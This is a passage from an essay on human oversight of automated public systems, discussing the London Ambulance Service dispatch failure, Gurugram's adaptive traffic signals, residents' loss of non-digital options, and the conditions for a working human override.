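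Staff had coped with these problems for months because they had paper copies of each call and could correct the records and override the software's choice. At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, managers took away the paper copies and told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. They also merged three divisions into one operation for all of London, rearranged the control room, and separated the allocators from the radio operators who spoke to the crews.

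Ambulance stations also lost the discretion to decide which of their crews answered a call. Managers considered this practice outdated and expected the software to end it. They may have been right that an impartial rule would serve patients better, but crews went on swapping vehicles, and each swap left the software with a false record. The inquiry called the system an operational "straitjacket". Because the system always looked for the nearest ambulance, it also sent crews further and further from their home stations, into areas they didn't know.

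As the morning got busier, the errors fed on each other:

1. The software had the wrong location or status for some ambulances, so it sent the wrong ones, or sent several to the same patient.
2. It had fewer ambulances left to offer, and staff took longer to find one for the next call.
3. Every mismatch produced an error message. Messages that nobody dealt with produced more messages, which slowed the computer and pushed older ones off the top of the screen.
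4. Patients who were still waiting rang again. At the peak, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for someone to answer.
5. Crews arrived late to angry patients. In their frustration they may have pressed the buttons in the wrong order more often, which gave the software more false records.

The service carried fewer patients on each of those two days than on an average day that month, although managers suggested it had been unusually busy. The same rate of errors could become a much worse problem if staff corrected fewer of them. Suppose ten records an hour go wrong. The errors never build up if staff can correct up to twelve an hour, but if they can correct only six, the software has 20 false records after five hours.

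According to the inquiry, the computer system "did not fail in a technical sense" and worked the same way on 26 October as it had before. Its basic fault was inaccurate records, since with perfect ones it would probably have sent suitable ambulances. Its rigidity made this fault dangerous because staff could not correct it. Other causes were that the service had too few people answering calls, many staff lacked proper training, and managers had made many changes at once.

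The service recovered by returning decisions to staff. From the afternoon of 27 October, they took calls on the computer, printed them out, and rang the nearest station to agree on an ambulance, with more colleagues answering the phones. This worked reasonably well until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the system actually crashed. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out an ambulance. The backup server didn't take over because nobody had tested it with the printers staff now relied on. Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had missed no calls, then went back to paper and telephones.

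Some newspapers reported that patients had died because of the failures, but no coroner had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

Dispatchers couldn't reassign a single ambulance, but the software company could change almost anything in the program. It often rewrote parts at users' request without telling the project team, and some of these changes introduced new faults. Being able to change a system quickly therefore helps only if someone checks and records the changes.

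The inquiry recommended that the service bring software back in stages, taking up to four years. At first, the software would only suggest ambulances, and people would make the choice. Call-takers could act on the suggestions directly once everyone had confidence in them.

### Gurugram's traffic police

Gurugram, a city next to Delhi, has recently installed adaptive signals at more than 100 junctions. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode* reported that police often switched the signals off and directed traffic themselves. An officer near one busy junction said the signals worked in steady afternoon traffic but not in the morning and evening rush, when police took over to prevent queues a kilometre long. A senior officer also mentioned flooded roads and diversions, and said, "There are no specific protocols we follow."

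The Gurugram Metropolitan Development Authority, which runs the signals, was instead focusing on "zero manual intervention", the official in charge of the project told the newspaper.

By the definition used here, Gurugram's signals are not rigid at the level of single actions, because an officer can take over at any time. The police can also reach them remotely. Hindustan Times' *GMDA connects live feed from 109 smart signals with traffic tower* reported in 2025 that the authority had linked the signals to the police control room and posted an engineer there. It is less clear who could change the settings, or whether anyone in the city could change the objective.

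The cameras may explain part of the trouble at rush hour. They detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres, enough for about four or five cars in each lane. If the controller measures queues only from camera data, it cannot distinguish a queue of five cars from one of 150, though an officer standing at the junction can. This would be a problem of accuracy, and cameras with a longer range might solve it.

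The overrides could be evidence of a bad controller, of useful flexibility, or of both, depending on why the officers step in. Suppose they override the controller 40 times in a week. If 35 of those overrides are at the same four junctions on weekday evenings, the controller can't handle an ordinary rush hour, and the authority should fix it. If the other five are for flooded roads, the officers are dealing with something unusual, and the authority should want them to keep that ability. Gurugram probably has both kinds of override. But without a protocol, it is doubtful that anyone records the reasons, and the authority keeps no separate record of minor breakdowns.

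It also does not follow that the police do better than the software. The newspaper does not compare queues with and without police, and an officer who clears one junction may move the queue to the next.

"Zero manual intervention" is a reasonable hope if it means that officers rarely need to step in. It is dangerous as a target because the authority could meet it by removing the manual switch instead of improving the controller. The London Ambulance Service came close to zero manual intervention on the morning of 26 October. The authority doesn't seem to be removing manual control. According to Hindustan Times' *GMDA plans more traffic signals that adjust to traffic flow*, a tender from November 2026 is for 15 more controllers that can run in manual, automatic and vehicle-responsive modes. It also includes 228 signal heads for pedestrians, though this doesn't mean that the software counts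 pedestrians.

### When automation widens people's options

Defenders of adaptive signals can fairly point out that fixed timetables are rigid too. Mirjalili says a timetable can leave an empty road on green while a long queue waits at red. An engineer can't rewrite a timetable made for a typical Tuesday in the ten minutes after a water main bursts, whereas max-pressure control starts responding at the next update. Field trials support the case for adaptive signals. Al Asif and colleagues report that one version of max-pressure control cut travel time by 4% compared with a well-optimised timetable, and that a simpler relative generally reduced delays at seven junctions in India and Indonesia. Mirjalili cites a pilot in Pittsburgh that cut travel time by 25% and waiting by 40%.

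There is a good argument for letting software choose individual actions, such as when a traffic light turns green, since nobody was making each of those choices under a fixed timetable. But the software responds only to what its objective counts. A controller that counts only vehicles won't respond to a football crowd arriving on foot, and a timetable that guarantees crossing time in every cycle would serve the crowd better.

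Automation therefore gives operators more options when it adds something they couldn't do and leaves their existing choices available, and fewer when it takes over a choice they used to make and gives them no way to correct it. The same software can do either. London's dispatchers liked the computerised address directory, which found callers faster than a map book, and until 26 October they could use it and still choose the ambulance themselves.

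Before it switches a system on, a city can list what its staff can change now at each of the three levels and check which of those changes they could still make afterwards. Some losses will be acceptable, but the engineer needs to be able to lengthen the crossing time outside the school.

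## What residents lose when the automated route is the only one

Residents can lose options to automation just as engineers can. When a city automates parking, fares or permits, it often closes the older ways of using the service. Suppose a city's parking meters take cash and bank cards. The city adds three parking apps, stops accepting cash, and announces that drivers now have four ways to pay instead of two. Whether this makes drivers freer depends on how freedom is measured.

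### Counting the options

The simplest measure is the number of options, and the best-known argument for it comes from two economists, Pattanaik and Xu (1990). They start from three assumptions about when one list of options gives a person more freedom than another:

1. Any two lists with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can pay only in cash is as free as someone who can pay only with app A.
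2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two lists doesn't change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option that both contain.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three has to rank lists by counting, which they call a "naive principle". The parking example shows how the proof works. Cash alone offers as much freedom as app A alone, so cash and a card offer as much as app A and a card. Apps A and B offer more than app A alone, so apps A and B and a card offer more than app A and a card. Adding app C increases freedom again in the same way. A card and three apps therefore offer more freedom than cash and a card.

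The city's announcement misuses this result, because the theorem is about the options that one person can choose from. Different drivers can use different parts of the city's list:

| Driver | Usable ways to pay before | Usable ways to pay afterwards | Best way to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bank card and a smartphone, prefers apps | 2 | 4 | Better |
| Has a bank card but no smartphone, prefers the card | 2 | 1 | The same |
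| Has neither | 1 | 0 | Gone |

The city's count has doubled, but one driver has lost an option and another can no longer park legally. The theorem doesn't cover the second driver, because it ranks only lists with at least one option.

Another problem with counting options is that the first driver's freedom supposedly doubles even if the three apps are almost identical. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces this to the assumption that every single option offers the same freedom. He weakens the other two assumptions until few people would dispute them, so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, and removing an option that two lists share may change how they rank. The only rankings that fit all three assumptions still depend on the number of options, though options beyond some limit may add nothing. If that limit is one, all lists offer the same freedom.

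Treating all cases with only one option as equally good makes sense only if we know nothing about how good each option is. A driver without a smartphone knows that being able to pay only in cash is better than being able to pay only through an app.

The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that the value of the options matters. Foster summarises his approach as focusing on people's real freedom to do and be what they value and have reason to value. For a driver who needs to park near a clinic, that freedom means being able to see the doctor, and three similar parking apps make that no easier than one.

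A city could instead judge each driver's list by its best option, as the last column of the table does. This measure shows a loss for the driver who loses every option, but it gives no value to options that people don't normally use. If the first driver always pays by app, the measure would show no loss if the city removed the card machine as well, even though the driver would need it if their phone battery died.

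Foster's third method allows for people who don't yet know what they will want. One list offers at least as much freedom as another only if it is at least as good under every preference the person might later have. On most days the first driver would prefer three apps to cash and a card, but with a flat battery they would prefer the cash and card, so neither list offers more freedom by this method. The three apps add little protection because they all depend on the same phone.

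### How many people are shut out

Drivers with neither a bank card nor a smartphone are a minority, but not a tiny one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, found in its 2023 survey that 4.2% of American households, or about 5.6 million, had no bank account. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 90% of American adults owned a smartphone, but only 76% of those aged 65 and over did. Smartphone ownership among older people had been rising, so the gap is probably smaller now.

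If 5% of a city's adults have no bank account and 10% have no smartphone, a service that requires both shuts out between 10% and 15% of them. The city can't just add the two figures, because some people have neither.

Smartphone ownership is also only a rough guide to access. Someone who owns a smartphone may be unable to read a parking app's small print, or the phone may be too old to run the app. Systems that let drivers use whichever parking app they already have, such as the UK's National Parking Platform, don't help people who can't use any app.

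Other people own no smartphone but can still park because a daughter pays from her own phone. A survey of whether they could park would record no problem. But they used to pay for themselves and now depend on her, and they may have no way to park while she is on a plane. To find out who is shut out, a city therefore has to ask how people paid, and also survey people who have stopped coming. A questionnaire inside the parking app would miss most of those affected.

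### Three different losses

Suppose a house fire has destroyed a resident's papers, and she needs a new parking permit. The city's website won't accept her application unless she uploads a recent utility bill. She could lose three different things:

- **A non-digital route.** The city has closed its permit counter, so the website is the only way to apply.
- **A person who can make an exception.** The counter is still open, but the clerk fills in the same form and can't submit it without the bill either.
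- **The practical possibility of disobeying.** Her street now has a barrier that opens only for permit holders, so she can't park there, accept a fine and explain about the fire when she appeals.

Restoring one of these doesn't restore the others. Reopening the counter would help a neighbour who has no computer, but the woman whose papers burned needs a clerk with the authority to accept a letter from the fire service in place of them. An online form with a box for unusual cases would help her if an official read it, but it wouldn't help the neighbour.

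The loss of exceptions is easy to miss because the service counter looks the same as before. A city can keep its counters open and still give residents no choice, if the officials who wrote the software's specification have already settled every case. To test whether residents have a choice, the city can count the applications that clerks approved last year and the website would have refused. If there were none, the counter is only another way to fill in the website's form.

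### When disobeying becomes impossible

The barrier on her street is an example of what the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls technological management. An ordinary law sets a rule and penalises people after they break it, whereas technological management makes the forbidden act impossible. It therefore limits people's practical options, not just their "paper" ones (Brownsword, 2019, *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*).

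A regulator that wants to stop people from doing something can build the rule into a product or a place instead of writing a law. People then encounter only what they can and can't do, and may never learn the reason. Brownsword's *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) gives the example of a shop. An alarm that sounds when someone leaves with unpaid goods supports the law against theft, but a thief can still run. Exit doors that stay shut until the customer has paid remove the choice of whether to obey the law.

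Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, studies such designs when a government requires them, and calls them impossibility structures. They are meant to make a crime practically impossible, and they apply to everyone, not just to people whom a court has found likely to offend. By his definition, a red-light camera is not an impossibility structure, because drivers can still run the light and pay the fine. If every car had to have a device that brakes automatically at a red light, that device would be one.

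In the 1970s, the US government briefly required new cars to have a device that kept them from starting unless the seat belts were fastened. The Department of Transportation estimated that the system would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year, according to Brownsword. After a public outcry, Congress forbade the department from requiring it. If the estimate was roughly right, many people died or were injured so that Americans could drive without a seat belt. The freedom to override a device is worth more when the device is a shut gate or a speed limiter.

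### A gate that will not open

Suppose a metro system has open platforms and inspectors who fine passengers without tickets. The city then replaces the inspectors with gates that open only when a passenger pays by phone or card.

The gates have advantages. Nobody gets a fine or a criminal record for an unpaid fare, and inspectors can't pick on passengers because of their race. Rich likewise argues that impossibility structures in general apply to everyone alike, spare innocent people from being stopped, and save the cost of investigating and punishing offences.

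The gates also stop people who have good reason to break the rule, such as a father whose small child has run through ahead of him. On an open platform he would follow the child, and no sensible inspector would fine him. At the gate he needs somebody to let him through.

A passenger wrongly refused by a ticket gate has nothing to appeal. If an inspector issues a fine by mistake, the passenger can contest it using its date and reference number. A passenger whom the gate refuses by mistake misses the train and may not know whether the fault was in the card, the gate or the account. If 200 passengers a day have the same trouble, each may think it happened only to them.

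Rich thinks this can protect bad laws as well as bad software. People often challenge an unjust law by breaking it and contesting the conviction. He cites Mildred and Richard Loving, whose convictions led the US Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. Public trials also let people see what a law does, while a design that quietly removes an option may leave people unaware that there is anything to object to. A fare gate seems unlikely to hold back social progress in this way, but the concern is much stronger for controls on where people may go, such as the health codes that officials in Zhengzhou used against a bank's customers.

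No gate stops everyone, and Rich expects the remaining offenders to be the most determined ones. In a metro station they are also likely to be the most agile. A fit teenager can vault the gate, while an elderly passenger whose card has been wrongly refused can't, even though the passenger has a better reason to get through.

### A speed limiter in an emergency

Rich's example of useful lawbreaking is a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital. Prosecutors usually drop such cases, or a court accepts that the driver had no better choice. If the hospital is 10 kilometres away, driving at 80 kilometres an hour instead of the permitted 50 saves four and a half minutes. A limiter set at 50 prevents the driver from saving that time, whatever the reason for speeding.

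Rich suggests an exception for emergencies that designers can foresee, but warns that people will abuse it. Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose speed limiters with no exceptions would prevent 20 road deaths a year in a region, and would cause two by delaying people on their way to hospital:

| Design | Deaths prevented on the road | Deaths caused by delay | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
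| No exception | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Emergency button that drivers often abuse | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Emergency button, with a record that the driver must explain | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The strict limiter saves more lives than one with an override button that drivers abuse, so adding an exception doesn't always improve a rule. The button is worth having only if its abuse causes fewer than two deaths a year. Requiring drivers to explain each use afterwards may keep abuse below that level, because they can still break the rule at once, but a person later judges their reason. Staff would have to read the explanations, since drivers would soon learn if nobody did.

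In 2019, Brownsword described a European proposal for devices that would ensure new cars kept to the speed limit. The rule that has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024 is much weaker. A system that only warns the driver satisfies it, and the driver can override the system or switch it off. Drivers can therefore still choose their speed, but those who like speeding can ignore the system.

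Rich's position would allow a strict limiter, because speeding is usually a strict-liability crime, meaning one that needs no guilty intent. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes him as saying that perfect prevention of such crimes is permissible and may be good policy "if implemented properly". He thinks the threat to individual freedom is too great for most other crimes, because people have a right to be free in their thoughts, even when they think about committing crimes.

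Brownsword's broader concern is that people who can't do wrong can't choose to do right either, and he is inclined to see that choice as essential to human dignity. In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (2006), he also raises the objection that leaving people free to do wrong puts others at risk, and that it isn't clear why the chance to be good should matter more than their physical safety. In his later article, he nevertheless counts the conditions for moral agency among the things regulators must protect first.

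The objection seems decisive for a single speed limiter. A driver who can't speed still has many other chances to be considerate, and without the limiter a pedestrian could be killed. Brownsword's argument is stronger against a city where such controls are everywhere, because residents there would get little practice in deciding how to behave. But it gives no way to tell how many controls are too many, so a city still has to judge each gate and limiter by what it prevents and whom it stops.

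### Rights to a non-digital route

Some governments have begun to protect people who can't or don't want to use digital services. In January 2024, the Brussels parliament passed an ordinance that requires public bodies to offer their procedures online, but also to keep a physical counter, a telephone service and contact by post.

Two Swiss cantons have taken a more general approach. In June 2023, voters in Geneva added a right to digital integrity to the cantonal constitution, which includes a right to a life offline. Neuchâtel's voters approved a similar right in November 2024. Both proposals won more than 90% of the vote.

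The Brussels wording is easier to use because a resident can check whether an office has a counter, a telephone number and a postal address. Someone in Geneva who can't apply for a permit on paper would have to argue that the right to a life offline includes paper permits, and a court might disagree. But Geneva's constitutional right, unlike the Brussels list, can cover services that nobody had thought of when voters approved it.

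These laws mainly deal with the loss of a non-digital route. A right to visit a counter doesn't give the clerk the power to accept a letter from the fire service, and a right to live offline doesn't let a driver pass a barrier. The laws are also aimed at the state, so they may not help a driver in a private car park. Even a route that exists in law can be almost useless in practice if the counter opens for two hours on Tuesdays or nobody answers the phone.

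### What a fair comparison counts

The case for automated services is strong. A nurse coming off a late shift can renew her permit online at midnight. A wheelchair user doesn't have to travel to the town hall, and a deaf resident doesn't have to use a telephone. Driverless taxis give blind residents another way to travel. Automation also removes the risk that a clerk with discretion will take a dislike to someone's accent. Keeping a non-automated route open as well costs money that the city could spend on something else.

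Most of these are reasons to open the automated route rather than to close the old one. Suppose 100,000 residents renew a permit each year, and 96,000 of them save 20 minutes by using the website instead of the counter. Together they save 32,000 hours a year, whether or not the counter stays open. Closing the counter saves the city the cost of running it.

Suppose the permit counter costs 400,000 a year and 4,000 people still use it. Of these, 3,000 could manage the website with some trouble, and 1,000 couldn't use it at all. Closing the counter would save 400 a year for each person it shut out. That might be reasonable if the counter handled boat moorings, but not if residents needed it to claim help with their rent.

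The city may also have cheaper ways to reach the same people. If a telephone line costs 80,000 a year and can serve 700 of the 1,000, and an official can visit each of the other 300 at home for 200, the total is 140,000. The city still saves 260,000, and nobody is shut out. But the staff who answer the telephone and make the visits need the authority to make exceptions, or the woman whose papers burned will be no better off.

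Cities often justify closing a counter by pointing out that fewer people use it each year. Suppose a counter has 4,000 visitors, of whom 3,000 can manage the website. If those 3,000 gradually switch to it, the cost per visitor rises from 100 to 400 and the counter looks like a waste of money, yet closing it would still shut out the other 1,000. The falling number of visitors shows that the website suits the people who switched, but it is little evidence that the rest could use it.

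The speed limiter is a harder case than the service counter because keeping the old option reduces the limiter's benefit. People who use a website lose nothing when a counter stays open, but an ungated entrance next to a fare gate defeats the purpose of the gate. Anyone who wants to keep disobedience possible has to accept some unpaid fares or speeding, and should say how much.

A fair comparison must also include the days when the website is down. While the counter is open, residents with urgent applications can queue there on those days. Once it closes, even the 96,000 residents who never used the counter have no alternative, and the city depends more on the website.

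## What a working human override requires

An override is a human act that stops, replaces or alters what an automated system is doing. The woman whose papers burned needed a clerk who could override the permit website, and an engineer needs the same kind of power over traffic signals that start to endanger pedestrians. Vendors often promise an override, but the word covers several acts, and a system that allows one may not allow the others.

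### Four ways to intervene

In an ambulance service, the acts look like this:

| Act | What people do | Who chooses the ambulance for the next call |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one output | The dispatcher sends a different ambulance from the one proposed | The software, by the same rule |
| Stop the system | The dispatcher switches the software off for the night | The dispatcher |
| Change the objective | The service has the software weigh urgency as well as distance | The software, by a new rule |
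| Retire the system | The service ends the contract and removes the software | Staff or another system, from then on |

Operators must be able to replace an output or stop the system within minutes. Changing its objective can take weeks, and retiring it can take years if the city is locked in.

Suppose ambulance dispatch software saves a minute on each call compared with a dispatcher choosing by hand, and 40 calls will come in over the next hour. The software is about to send one patient an ambulance that would arrive ten minutes later than the best one available. If the dispatcher can replace that single choice, she saves the patient ten minutes and delays nobody. If she can only stop the software, and restarting it takes an hour, she saves the patient ten minutes but delays 40 others by a minute each, so she may well let the bad choice stand even though she has a working stop button.

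The more a service depends on the software at a given moment, the more it loses when someone switches the software off. But a dispatcher who can only replace single outputs is no better equipped when the software has the wrong position for half the fleet. She has to do its whole job by hand while reading its wrong suggestions, and she would be better off switching it off.

### Six conditions for an override

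Suppose a sensor at a water utility fails at two in the morning, and the pump software starts raising the pressure in an old main. The main will burst in 20 minutes. The operator on duty has a working stop button on her desk.

To prevent the burst, she has to find out that the pressure is rising, and find out soon enough to act. She has to know how to run the pumps herself. Her employer has to allow her to take over, and there has to be some way of running the pumps without the software. She also has to be willing to do it, which she may not be if she expects to suffer for it. Any of these can go wrong:

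| Condition | How it can fail while the button works |
|---|---|
| Information | Her screen shows the reading from the broken sensor |
| Time | The alarm sounds after 18 minutes, and she needs five to work out which main is affected |
| Skill | She stops the pumps too abruptly, and the pressure wave bursts the main anyway |
| Authority | Only the duty manager may order a stop, and he isn't answering his phone |
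| A fallback state | Stopping the software also stops the pumps, and a hospital on a hill runs out of water |
| No penalty | A colleague got a written warning last month for a needless stop, so she waits for more proof |

If each of the six conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold at once only 53% of the time. Making one of them certain raises that to 59%. In an emergency they are likely to fail together, because a storm that breaks sensors also keeps the operator busy.

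On a single morning in 1992, managers at the London Ambulance Service took away staff's paper records and their authority to choose a different ambulance, removing at least two of the conditions for a working human override.

The penalty is the condition managers most easily overlook, because punishing needless stops looks like good discipline. Suppose a stop costs the utility 2,000 and a burst main costs 200,000. Stopping the pumps is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a burst is above 1%. If operators stop them 100 times and prevent five bursts, they spend 200,000 to avoid a million in burst costs, even though 95 of the stops were unnecessary. A manager who judges each stop by its result will reprimand operators 95 times for following a good policy. A target of "zero manual intervention", like Gurugram's, could discourage officers in the same way if their superiors ever enforced it.

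### When everyone needs help at once

An operator can meet all six conditions for one vehicle and still fail because too many others need her at once. Suppose a city has 1,500 driverless vehicles and 50 remote operators, and a power cut makes every vehicle request help at the same moment. Each operator then has 30 vehicles to handle. If each request takes two minutes, vehicles wait an average of 29 minutes for help, and the last ones wait 58.

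On a normal day the same 50 people look like more than enough. The number of staff that the requests keep busy is

N × s / (T + s)

where N is the number of vehicles, s is the number of minutes that each request takes, and T is the number of minutes a vehicle drives between requests. If a vehicle drives for five hours between requests, about 10 of the 50 are busy at any time. If dark traffic lights make it ask every 20 minutes, the vehicles need about 136 staff.

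With only 50 people, the staff can help 25 vehicles a minute, so each vehicle gets help once an hour. In that hour it drives for 20 minutes, waits 38 minutes for help, and spends two being helped. At any moment, about 1,000 of the 1,500 vehicles are standing still. Waymo's remote staff fell behind on requests in much the same way during the San Francisco blackout, though with far fewer cars.

Hiring more people is expensive. With 500 staff, the last vehicle in the first example would wait only four minutes, but on a normal day about 490 of the staff would have nothing to do. It is usually cheaper to make requests shorter or rarer, or to let one person answer many of them with a single instruction.

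An engineer might oversee 300 self-adjusting junctions. If a storm leaves 60 of them badly timed and each takes five minutes to understand and correct, correcting them all takes five hours. A command that moves a whole district to its stored timetable might take a minute, but it would also switch junctions that were working well, and a mistaken command would affect the whole district at once. The engineer therefore also needs a way to correct single junctions.

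A ratio such as "one operator for every 30 vehicles" is of little use unless the city also knows how many vehicles could need help at the same time, how long each request takes to handle, and what a vehicle does while it waits.

### The case for a human in the loop

Lawmakers have relied heavily on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. In this debate, oversight usually means that a person checks each decision and can overrule it. Spelled out, the case for it needs four claims and a conclusion:

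1. Software makes mistakes, and it leaves out facts that matter in particular cases.
2. A person who checks its output can usually tell when this has happened.
3. The person will then overrule it, and will mostly leave it alone otherwise.
4. What the person does instead will usually turn out better.
5. So a service with a person checking will make fewer serious mistakes than the software would alone, and someone will remain answerable for each decision.

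A human override is attractive because it seems to combine the consistency of software with the judgement of a person. It also looks harmless, since even a person who catches only a few errors is more useful than no reviewer.

But a checker can add errors as well. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. The checker catches 30 of the wrong ones, which is a respectable 60%, and also overrules 5% of the 950 good ones, or about 48. The service now makes about 68 mistakes instead of 50. Checking reduces the number of mistakes only if

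e × h > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, h is the share of those that the checker corrects, and f is the share of good decisions that the checker spoils. With these numbers, f has to be below about 3.2%. The better the software, the more careful the checker has to be.

This sum treats every error as equally bad. If the 30 errors the checker caught would each have injured somebody, and the 48 new ones each delay a driver by a minute, the checker is well worth having.

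### Green's two objections

In practice, people who check automated decisions often fail this test, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

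One objection to policies that require human oversight is that people can't do what the policies ask. An official who approves everything without reading it satisfies a rule against purely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. When judges in several parts of the United States overruled risk scores, they often did so to detain defendants whose scores favored release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

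Some policies call for meaningful oversight, but Green found that none of them defines it. They suggest that the official must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying too much on the software. Green objects that many officials can already disagree and tend to do so in harmful ways. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

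Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. If officials trust a system so little that they want people to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose unless it is allowed to change decisions, and that if it does change them, it has to be good enough to do so.

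Having a person in the loop also lets an agency promote an algorithm's accuracy while playing down its influence on decisions. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers, then called it only a "second opinion" when people objected.

Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge may not learn for years whether the prediction was right, and may never learn what a detained defendant would have done. An engineer who overrules a traffic signal can see the effect on the queue within minutes. The first objection therefore applies more strongly to Haidian's crime predictions than to signals or pumps, where operators get quick feedback, but the second applies to all of them. A city makes the mistake Green describes if it buys a poor signal controller because "an engineer can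 always step in", especially if that engineer is also responsible for 299 other junctions.

Green proposes that an agency publish evidence that a system suits its purpose and that people can really oversee it. The agency would also need public approval before using the system. Green doesn't want officials to follow software blindly, and he accepts that better design may help, for instance by requiring them to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice.

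### Who takes the blame

Oversight is also meant to keep someone accountable, but the blame may fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for something they had little control over, because an operator can absorb blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Software controls a modern airliner for most of its flight, but American rules make the pilots responsible throughout, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016).

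The queue of 1,500 vehicles shows how this could happen in a city. Suppose the 1,400th vehicle is blocking an ambulance. A remote worker reaches it after 54 minutes and, in the two minutes she has for it, sends it the wrong way. Investigators can find her name and the exact second of her mistake much more easily than the meeting where somebody decided that 50 staff would be enough.

Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the technology blamed its users. Yet Green notes that the chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the system.

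Operators are sometimes at fault, and the idea of a crumple zone shouldn't excuse all of them. The six conditions help tell the cases apart. If the water operator had the right reading, enough time, the training, permission, a safe way to run the pumps and nothing to fear, but ignored the alarm, the burst main is her fault. If her screen showed a false reading, whoever designed it without a second sensor is more to blame.

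### Call screeners who overruled a faulty score

The best evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes in real public work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call screeners answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turned hundreds of facts from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, which a screener could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

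Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova could study errors that no experiment could ethically have created. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

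The screeners did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, up from 58%.

They also resisted it when it was wrong:

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All those marked as mandatory | 66% |
| Those marked as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, true score higher | Almost 60% |
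| Shown score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Screeners were especially good at noticing scores that were too low. The families in those cases also turned out to need help more often. When the county investigated reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, it offered services in more than half of those where the score was too low and in 15% of the others.

The results are less impressive for scores that were too high. Screeners still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, and below the highest scores they showed no strong tendency to discount an exaggerated risk. Many of the scoring errors were also small. The researchers mainly judged screeners' decisions against the score the tool should have given, which could itself be wrong about a family.

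Even so, the study is serious evidence against the claim that people can't oversee software, and Green cites it as an exception. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners succeeded because they could still hear the call and look up the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Of the six conditions, they had information, time and skill, as well as the authority to disagree, though sometimes with a supervisor's approval, and they could fall back on their old way of judging a report.

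The researchers drew these explanations from their analysis and from talking to county staff, and did not test them separately. They also ask whether screeners hired after 2016, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. A city with the same worry could train new dispatchers to work without the software before letting them use it.

The screeners apparently never realised that the tool was faulty. It showed them only a score, not the facts behind it, so they could correct a case without seeing the zeros it had in common with the others. Someone has to collect the overrides and look for patterns, or people will keep correcting the same fault one case at a time.

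### Meaningful human control

The studies so far ask whether a person can correct a system's output. Philosophers have asked what it would take for people to control a system even when nobody is correcting it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that machines would do harm for which nobody was responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it:

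- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** Somebody involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for what it does.

They adapt this from the debate about free will. On one view in that debate, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons, even if they couldn't have done anything else.

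Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, and a traffic centre can fail both even with an engineer at every screen. An automatic lift can meet both because it goes where passengers ask, stops when something blocks the door, and has an owner and an inspector who know their duties.

Suppose the city wants children to cross safely outside the new school, but its signal controller counts only vehicles. The controller fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to one of the city's reasons, even if engineers are watching it. Adding pedestrians to its objective or setting a minimum crossing time would fix this. An engineer who intervenes by hand every morning makes the service respond to the children only while she is at her desk.

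Tracing fails if knowledge and responsibility belong to different people. For example, the engineer on duty may be responsible for a junction without ever having seen the controller's secret formula, while the vendor's programmer knows the formula but not the street, and the councillor who approved the purchase knows neither. The city could meet the condition by naming one senior engineer who has to approve the controller's objective and limits, and requiring the vendor to explain the controller to her until she is willing to sign.

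The old timetable did well on tracing because one engineer wrote it and could explain it, but badly on tracking because it did not adjust for a football crowd. Replacing it with an adaptive controller can therefore increase human control by improving tracking, and reduce it by weakening tracing.

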